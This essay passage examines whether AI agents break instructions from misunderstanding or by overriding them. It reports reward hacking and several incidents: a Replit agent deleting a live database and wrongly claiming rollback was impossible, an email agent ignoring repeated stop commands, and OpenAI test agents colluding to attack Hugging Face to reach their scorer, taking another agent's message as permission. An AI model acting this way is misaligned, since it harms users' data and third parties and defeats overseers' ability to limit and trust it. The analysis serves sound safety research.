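METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and recent figures from AI companies show how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often agents independently completed real research tasks at the company. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

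In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that the benchmark trend misleads people about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for failures caused by unclear requests and faulty tools rather than by the model.

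METR times contractors who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. This explains part of the 33-fold gap, but not all of it. But OpenAI's figures also show clear progress, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. As in METR's data, the tasks an agent completes dependably are much shorter than those it completes about half the time.

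METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

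These results fit the way developers train models, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether the model succeeded. It often takes judgment, too, to decide whether an agent has respected the intent of a vague instruction, so models may have improved less at following such instructions than their rapid gains in programming suggest.

### Scores when a model cheats

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

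The choice of whether to count cheating as failure or success can outweigh every other source of uncertainty. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure, almost seven working weeks, is far beyond what the tasks can measure, so we can't take it literally. METR didn't regard either figure as robust.

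Neither scoring method isolates what the model can do. Counting every run in which it cheats as a failure may underestimate its capability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting those runs as successes treats breaking the rules as a skill. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 24, or more than four doublings, so it is hard to place the model on the trend without deciding how much obedience should count.

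Cheating also fits poorly with the critics' view that models fail because their comprehension is brittle. A model that exploits a scoring program has usually worked out how the program measures success, which requires some grasp of the task. Its failure to do what the user wanted may instead reflect what training rewarded.

Developers can reduce such behaviour. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A difference this large suggests that the behaviour isn't a fixed property of scaled networks. However, this was the company's own test, reported on a launch page. Even zero failures in 100 attempts, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned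 the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

### Extrapolating in both directions

The trends count most heavily against the claim that this kind of network can't acquire some particular ability. They also weaken the claim that reliability doesn't improve as models do. GPT-4 failed most 20-minute tasks in METR's set, and models from 2025 passed about 80% of them. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple, checkable requirements, have risen too.

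These gains are much weaker evidence against the claim that people can't foresee the remaining failures. A horizon is an average over tasks, so it can double without anyone getting better at predicting which tasks will go wrong. The Princeton agent reliability scores, which are meant to measure this more directly, have risen slowly.

Optimists can't close this gap by extrapolating the trend. METR points out that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential early on, when small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where it will flatten. The slope can also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal Anthropic data to estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto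 freno a la IA* (2026). The range was 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Critics face the same difficulty when they extrapolate from a plateau. In August 2025, tdko noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes and doubted that any model would reach eight times that by the end of the year. He was right, since Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes in December. Extrapolating from 20, 25 and 27 minutes would have given about half an hour for the following spring, but by May 2026 METR had measured a horizon of just over three hours.

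## Agents that broke instructions in use

Benchmarks record a broken instruction as a failed task or a case of cheating. People who give an agent access to a live database or an inbox have more to lose, and some have watched an agent do exactly what they had told it not to do. Agents can disobey instructions they have understood, so such cases don't automatically support the first two steps of the critics' argument, although critics often take them as proof that the agent never understood the instruction.

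### Misread, lost or overridden

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and tells it to delete nothing without asking, and the agent deletes a photo. It may have misread the instruction, perhaps as covering documents but not images. It may have understood the instruction but later lost track of it, either because the instruction was no longer in its context or because the agent overlooked it among hours of later material. Or it may have remembered the instruction but disregarded it to pursue another aim, such as finishing the job.

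The result is the same in each case, so we need other evidence to tell which one occurred. The best evidence comes from records made before the deletion, or from rerunning the situation with one thing changed.

| Cause | What the records would show | What should prevent the deletion in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | Reasoning that treats the deletion as allowed | Clearer wording |
| Lost | No instruction in the agent's working text, or no attention to it | A reminder just before the deletion |
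| Overridden | Reasoning that mentions the instruction and goes ahead | Removing the competing aim |

These signs aren't conclusive. An agent's written reasoning can omit what drove its choice, so if the record never mentions the instruction, the agent may have either lost track of it or overridden it. The causes can also combine, since an agent strongly driven to finish may be quicker to settle on a convenient misreading.

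An agent's own explanation of why it broke an instruction is the easiest evidence to get, but it is weak. By the time someone asks, the conversation contains the deletion and an angry user, and the model produces an explanation that fits both. It can reread what it did, but it can't reliably access the computation that led to it. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with the Spanish passages showed that a model's reports and its actions can depend on different representations.

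### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from requests in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after some queries came back empty, run commands without authorisation and violated an instruction to wait for human approval.

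This confession describes an overridden instruction, but most of it was already in Lemkin's question. According to Tom's Hardware, he had asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. A model that tends to agree with its user might well have accepted the charge and added a human-sounding motive, whatever the real cause.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's documentation, as The Stack points out, described a rollback that reverses database changes. Since the agent was wrong about its own platform, there is little reason to believe its claim that it panicked, which nobody can check.

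The other evidence doesn't settle the cause either. The Register reports that the agent violated a freeze again on 20 July, so the first violation wasn't isolated. Lemkin also said he had given it an instruction eleven times in capital letters, though he seems to have meant one about invented records, not the deletion. The repetition makes a simple misreading less likely, but the agent could have lost those instructions too. Lemkin complained that such services had no way to enforce a freeze, which suggests that his was only a request in the conversation.

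Lemkin's experience was a good reason not to trust that product with a live database in July 2025, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the model understood the word "freeze".

### The inbox that was too large

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. In posts that Willison quotes, she says this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction, which is probably why the agent began deleting mail.

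This is close to running the same task twice with one thing changed. The agent had apparently followed the instruction on the small inbox, but on the large one it lost the instruction and then broke it. If the agent had misread the instruction, it would probably have failed on the small inbox too. The case also fits the tests in which models follow requirements less and less as a conversation continues. It is also an example of distribution shift, because the inbox Yue had used for testing lacked the feature that caused the failure.

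But compaction can't explain everything. The screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it continued to run commands. Those messages were new, so the summary couldn't have removed them. The software may not have passed them to the model until the agent finished a batch of work, or the model may have received them and carried on. Yue finally ran to the computer that hosted the agent to stop it.

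A competing instruction may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand, but might have missed some. A lost instruction remains the best explanation, though there is some doubt about why the agent was so proactive and more about why it didn't stop.

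### The attack on Hugging Face

The most thoroughly documented case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

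According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal model, which OpenAI's technical report describes as a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

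METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and that agents often acknowledged they were going beyond those instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They saw no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. Before the investigation, it was unclear whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules, and Fortune (2026) suggested that they may not have considered their work cheating.

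This is much better evidence than the Replit agent's confession, because the agents wrote it before or during the attack and nobody had accused them of anything. But it comes from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so we don't know what share of the agents had the same awareness. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. OpenAI quotes an agent that noted the group had moved away from the original challenge.

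The competing aim was to pass the evaluation. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system tagged 97 as interested in the program that would score them and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding or reaching the scoring program was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions for about 30%, though METR considers the two hard to separate. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. This disagreement hardly matters for the question of understanding, because in both accounts the agents put passing the test above the limits of the task.

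Impossible tasks seem to have strengthened that aim. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it.

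### What the agents did misunderstand

The agents made a serious mistake about the scoring. They had worked out the correct flags early on, but they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the permitted flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to appear to have followed the rule, which they could hardly have done without knowing what the rule required.

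Some agents were also confused about who could give them permission. One had paused because the user's request didn't extend to Hugging Face. When another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes, it treated the message as authorisation. The agent misunderstood something important about instructions, which supports the critics better than the rest of the case does. Training may have encouraged this, since OpenAI had taught its models to work with other agents on some tasks.

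The agents' ethical judgements were also uneven. A few refused to take part in the attack. Another agent did not refuse, but vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. The agent that had proposed the email complied. But over 90% of the 533 agents already exchanging messages before the attack soon joined it. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

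### Knowing what is meant without acting on it

METR had described a simpler form of this behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It is the same kind of cheating that complicates METR's time horizons. Models exploited flaws in the programs that scored them, although they could say, when asked, that the user didn't want this. That answer is more useful than a model's explanation of its motive, because a model has to understand the request to say whether the user would approve of a solution, but it doesn't have to know what caused its own behaviour. The answer still doesn't prove that the model was using this knowledge when it cheated.

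Rob Bensinger made the general point in a 2013 LessWrong post called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was replying to people who expected a superintelligent machine to be safe because it would understand what its makers meant. Bensinger agreed that it would understand, but a system's actions also depend on its goals, and better knowledge of the world doesn't change those goals. Its makers have to build it so that its understanding of people's wishes guides its choices.

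Ten years later, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett concluded that specifying what people value in a form that a machine could use had turned out to be easier than expected. He read the earlier literature on AI risk as treating this as part of the problem. GPT-4 could already tell good everyday outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and anyone could ask it for its judgement. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 was motivated by these judgements or that alignment was solved.

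Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that they had always expected capable systems to understand people. They thought the hard part was getting human values into a system's preferences, and that its ability to predict what people would say was no evidence that its preferences included those values. Barnett answered that his point was about having a usable standard of good and bad outcomes, which is more than a system's private understanding. Another objection is that a judge that is sound in everyday cases could fail if a powerful system searched for actions the judge would wrongly approve.

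Much of that dispute is about what people had predicted, and both main points can be true. Barnett's observation counts against step 1 of the critics' argument, because surface regularities alone would be a poor basis for sensible judgements about so many different situations. Bensinger's point is a reason not to conclude from those judgements that a model is trustworthy. The behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is consistent with both points, since they often recognised the limits of their task but went past them.

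A critic could answer that a system that breaks a rule doesn't really understand it. That is true by definition if understanding a rule means acting on it, but then shallow understanding can't explain the disobedience, because both terms describe the same behaviour. The critics' argument needs an explanation that would let us predict further failures. A model that puts its score first should fail in different cases from one that doesn't know what the words mean. If the score is the cause, failures should be concentrated in tasks that an agent can't complete honestly, and most of the failures in July 2026 were in such tasks.

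Better comprehension wouldn't solve this kind of problem, and greater ability might make it worse by giving an agent more ways to get round a limit. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's launch test evidently did not guarantee that the next version would do as well, though the tests may have differed. A model could fail in this way by misjudging its limits or by ignoring them, so the decision is stronger evidence for distrusting the model than for any explanation of why it failed.

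### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports don't normally include a denominator, the number of times agents did similar work without trouble. Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's risk as

risk = P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

where the second term is the average severity of the violations that occur, on a scale that runs up to 1. If deleting a live database has a severity of 1, an agent that does so once in 100 tasks has a risk of 0.01, and one that does so once in a million tasks has a risk of 0.000001. A report of one deletion is compatible with either.

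Even when we know some of the numbers, the failure rate depends on which agents we count. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI had launched, which suggests that the failure was rare. But they included nearly all the agents in contact with the group at the time, which suggests that agents normally took part once they had found the others.

The public also sees only some incidents, and only part of each. Lemkin and Yue both posted about their cases, but other users may not have noticed a failure or may have kept quiet. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's case, *Incident 1542* (2026), almost four months after the event. The entry relies on her account and one press report. It describes an attempt to delete her emails but doesn't establish how many she lost.

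Companies control much of the evidence about their own systems. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points to matters that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed in late August. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. But METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about the text.

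The investigation also had technical limits. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that these copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the falsifications METR found were small experiments.

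METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and determine whether the developer's remedies address the root cause. Tracing it would help to distinguish cases where an agent misread an instruction from cases where it overrode one, because a developer could check whether training had rewarded the violation.

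Test conditions can also exaggerate a problem. The ExploitGym agents had unusually large budgets, many impossible tasks and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal supporting software and standing instructions. That is the company's own result, and ordinary users also give agents impossible tasks. Still, the July figures don't apply directly to everyday use.

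More systematic reporting would fix some of these gaps. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and other Princeton researchers recommend a system like aviation's, in which people report incidents anonymously and in a standard form. Each report would include the type of failure, such as consistency or predictability. These categories describe how an agent failed, but a consistency failure could occur because the agent misread, lost or overrode an instruction. To tell these causes apart, a report would also need to include what the agent had in its working text, and what it wrote, just before it acted.

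## Building dependable systems from undependable models

In their sixth step, the critics conclude that nobody can trust a network with a goal because it fails unpredictably. But people rarely use a network on its own, and engineers often build dependable machines from parts that fail. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that computers lose and flip bits all the time, and that error correction lets us use them as if they didn't. The question is whether similar methods can work for language models.

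### When voting helps

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and we take the majority of three answers. The majority is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers raises accuracy to 97.2%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 99.1%. If the answers are always right or wrong together, accuracy stays at 90%. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of three independent answers lowers accuracy to 35%.

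Real models lie in between because they err more often on some questions than on others. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 45% of the time on the rest, which again averages 90%. A majority vote over three answers is right 93.6% of the time. But as we add votes, accuracy eventually falls back toward 90%, because a large majority is almost always right about the first group and almost always wrong about the second. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, with enough votes from one model, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

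Researchers often summarise shared errors by calculating how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The formula describes how much the vote varies, though, and not whether it is right. *Odds Law* also proves that a large enough majority still finds the truth if whatever the voters share never makes them more likely to be wrong than right. The errors that no number of votes can remove come from questions that mislead most of the voters.

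### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which reasoning models' accuracy had collapsed in Apple's experiment. Solving it with 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got one move in a thousand wrong would have practically no chance of finishing.

Their system asks a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time, and starts afresh at each step. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy:

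- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model returns a move and the new position. The system discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning, and keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

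1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 99.9% and a lead of three votes, each decision has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, which gives the system about a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need few extra votes. When the system was run, it made every move correctly.

The models in Apple's experiment did no better when given an algorithm, but they had to write out the whole solution in one response. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate on single moves stayed about the same as they added disks. This suggests that the models in Apple's experiment struggled more with keeping track of a long procedure than with applying its rules, although the two experiments used different algorithms.

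The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers knew how to divide it into steps and supplied the strategy. Each step had one right answer, so the system could count votes by exact match. The position of the disks contained everything needed for the next move. Errors were also close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. It is hard to think of office work with all these properties. Two good replies to a customer won't match word for word, and a wrong guess about what the customer wants will affect every later step.

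Step 10,241 came closest to failing. It needed 18 votes because some answers had the list of disks on a peg backwards, with disk 14 on top instead of disk 2. The two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print contain the same illegal move but record the new position differently, which split their votes. If most of the answers had contained the same error, the wrong answer would have won the vote.

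Meyerson and colleagues say their experiment tested execution, not the ability to work out a strategy. In a preliminary test, their system also had to divide the task into steps, and with enough votes it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. They suggest that agents given only one small step would be easier to confine and audit. That seems right, but such an agent can't detect when the task as a whole has departed from what the user wanted.

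### Different models with the same mistakes

Asking a model again can't correct a misreading it makes consistently, so averaging several runs reduces random error but not bias. Models from different companies might make different mistakes, but two studies from 2025 suggest they often make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, but accurate models also tended to share errors with accurate models from other developers.

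Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They compared each model only with models from other developers, and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, and some of the agreement between models may come from the questions. If a question has one tempting wrong option, models that err will tend to choose it. A mistake in the answer key would also make models that all found the right answer appear to share an error. Agents doing open-ended work may therefore not share their errors to the same degree.

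Shared errors can cancel the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. Models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote also gave weak models the same weight as the best one, which probably explains some of the gap.

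A model that reviews another's work has much the same problem. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Adding reviewers may not help much. *SLMJury* (2026) tried ten panels of three judges, and the best panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

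### What an outside check can guarantee

Sampling several answers and rejecting the bad ones worked well on instruction tests because a program could identify the bad ones. Such a program applies a fixed rule, so a mistake can't pass just by sounding plausible.

Mathematics has the strictest checks of this kind. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote a paper in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The work took eight days and exposed gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed, which the model then repaired. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the mathematicians found a gap in ChatGPT's proof only after another AI system, Aristotle, had finished a formal version. They had to translate that version back into ordinary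 language to discover that Aristotle had fixed the gap.

Software allows a wider range of checks. The first three rows of the table follow Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026), and the last row adds limits on what an agent can do.

| Check | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The right result on the inputs tried | Every other input |
| Checks while the program runs | Detection of a listed violation when it occurs | Violations that nobody listed |
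| Proof | The program meets its specification on every input | Whether the specification is right |
| Restricted permissions | The agent can't take the blocked actions | Harm through permitted actions |

A symbolic planner can similarly guarantee that a plan respects every constraint it receives, as long as its description of the world is accurate.

For agents, restricted permissions are probably the most useful of these. If Lemkin's agent had lacked permission to change the live database, it wouldn't have mattered whether the agent misread the freeze, lost track of it or ignored it. Restricting permissions limits the damage, which is the second condition in step 4, without anyone having to predict the model's behaviour. But this only works if the restrictions hold. OpenAI meant the agents in its hacking test to have no internet access, and they attacked Hugging Face anyway.

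Limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that tidies an inbox must be able to remove messages, and one that answers email must be able to send them, whatever they contain.

### Turning an instruction into a specification

A checker needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, and somebody has to derive it from an instruction in ordinary language. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. A proof that the program meets this specification would be valid, but useless as evidence that the program sorts lists.

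Their benchmark includes 182 faulty examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all of them pass verification. The designers chose faults that would pass, so the figure doesn't show how common they are in practice. But people do make such mistakes. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, which expert reviewers had labelled strong, although an empty list satisfied that one too.

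An instruction may also have two reasonable meanings. If someone asks a program to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. A proof can't establish which they meant, and Lahiri says only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a wrong reading can cause a checker to reject correct code or accept faulty code.

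The same thing happened with a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the published statement was vague, and the first AI solution settled one reading of it, but nobody was sure Erdős had intended that reading. Participants in an online forum then identified the version they considered correct, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved it. The proof checker could confirm both proofs, but people had to decide which problem to solve. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), an AI system wrote the formal statement as well as the proof, so the checker alone couldn't establish that the system had proved the conjecture people meant.

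One way to make the translation safer, used by Amster and colleagues, is to have one model describe the formal specification in plain English and a second model compare that description with the original request. The first model doesn't see the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to assume that the specification describes sorting. On the Dafny examples, this method caught 94.5% of the faulty specifications and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones. It would still let through about ten of the 182, and the faults were artificial.

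Another approach is to ask the user about concrete cases. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from a request and looks for inputs for which they give different outputs. If someone wants the elements shared by two lists, they might have to say whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the idea is promising because users can answer without reading formal notation.

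These methods reduce the critics' problem because a person can inspect a short specification before the agent acts, which is easier than watching thousands of actions. They don't remove it, because translating an instruction into a specification still depends on understanding the instruction. If the specification is wrong, the checks will enforce the mistake. Many instructions, such as a request to be tactful, have no formal specification.

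### Whether tools count as scaling

If a system owes part of its reliability to tests and conventional code, its success doesn't clearly support either side. Marcus argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. He cites leaked source code, including a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he says early symbolic AI researchers would have recognised. He also applies the term to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and to any chatbot that runs code.

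Others see tool use as a continuation of scaling. On their view, larger and better-trained models learn to write programs and decide when to run them, just as they learn to translate. They argue that although calculators are symbolic, they existed long before useful agents did, and what changed was the models' ability to use them. Marcus was already describing deep learning as one tool among many in 2018, so it isn't quite fair for some of his critics to complain that he used to call language models the wrong approach and now claims credit when the models use a code interpreter.

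The choice of definition largely decides what recent progress shows.

| What counts as scaling | What progress since 2023 suggests |
|---|---|
| Only larger networks, more data and more computation | Marcus is right that size alone wasn't enough, since much of the progress came from elsewhere |
| Later training as well | Step 5 looks weaker, because training improved instruction-following without changing the kind of network |
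| Tools and surrounding code as well | Step 6 fails for tasks where outside checks catch the errors or limit the harm |

Even the first row doesn't support the claim that reliability is impossible, because it doesn't show what networks can achieve with better training or tools. Optimists can make their position equally hard to test by calling every improvement "scaling". Both sides would need to settle on a definition before they look at the results.

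It would help to measure how much the model and the program around it each contribute. Marcus's essay can't show this because it doesn't compare Claude Code with the same model in a simpler program, or with a weaker model in the same program. The evidence from other systems is mixed. Meyerson and colleagues got a perfect result from a small model by organising its work well. *Model Capability Dominates*, however, found that giving each voter a different strategy for competition mathematics didn't help, and that the ability of the underlying model mattered more. In Amster and colleagues' tests, when the judge could also see the specification, the two-step method gained up to 27 points with the weakest judge and nothing with the strongest. Careful design and a better model can apparently substitute for each other on some tasks.

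### The brittleness of symbolic systems

Symbolic AI was known for brittleness long before language models were. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies built expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a narrow field such as diagnosing infections or configuring computers. These systems could do well within their field but give absurd answers just outside it. Lenat gave the example of a medical program that might diagnose a rusty old car with measles.

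Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to supply the common sense that AI programs of the time lacked, but decades of work never made it a general assistant that people could direct in ordinary language. The requirements for trustworthy AI that he later drew up with Marcus would therefore be hard for Cyc to meet too. Cyc's history doesn't rule out better symbolic systems, just as GPT-3's failures didn't rule out better neural networks.

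Symbolic systems do have an advantage when they fail, because a fixed set of rules gives the same answer every time and an engineer can trace which rule was responsible. Users may still be surprised, as with the imaginary booking program that failed on names like O'Brien, but someone can find and correct the fault. The cause of a network's wrong answer is rarely so easy to locate.

Hybrid systems have the weaknesses of both their neural and symbolic parts. Marcus reports an experiment at Tufts University in which a neural network combined with a symbolic planner solved a three-block Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which the hybrid hadn't seen in training, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural systems failed completely. This is good evidence for using a planner on such tasks, but the hybrid's success rate fell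 more than we would expect from the extra moves alone. Three blocks need at least seven moves and four need fifteen, so a constant error rate per move would give a success rate of about 90% (0.95^(15/7)). The planning method works for any number of blocks, so the additional failures may have come from recognising or moving them.

The design that Sheth and colleagues propose would face a similar difficulty. Its planner relies on a large library of known task types, which might not cover an unusual request, just as an expert system's rules might not have. The design's language model might also misread a request that the library does cover. Sheth and colleagues don't measure how often either problem would occur.

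Adding rules also does not necessarily make a system easier to predict. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess". An engineer can check any one of its 486 branch points, but predicting how they will behave together is much harder.
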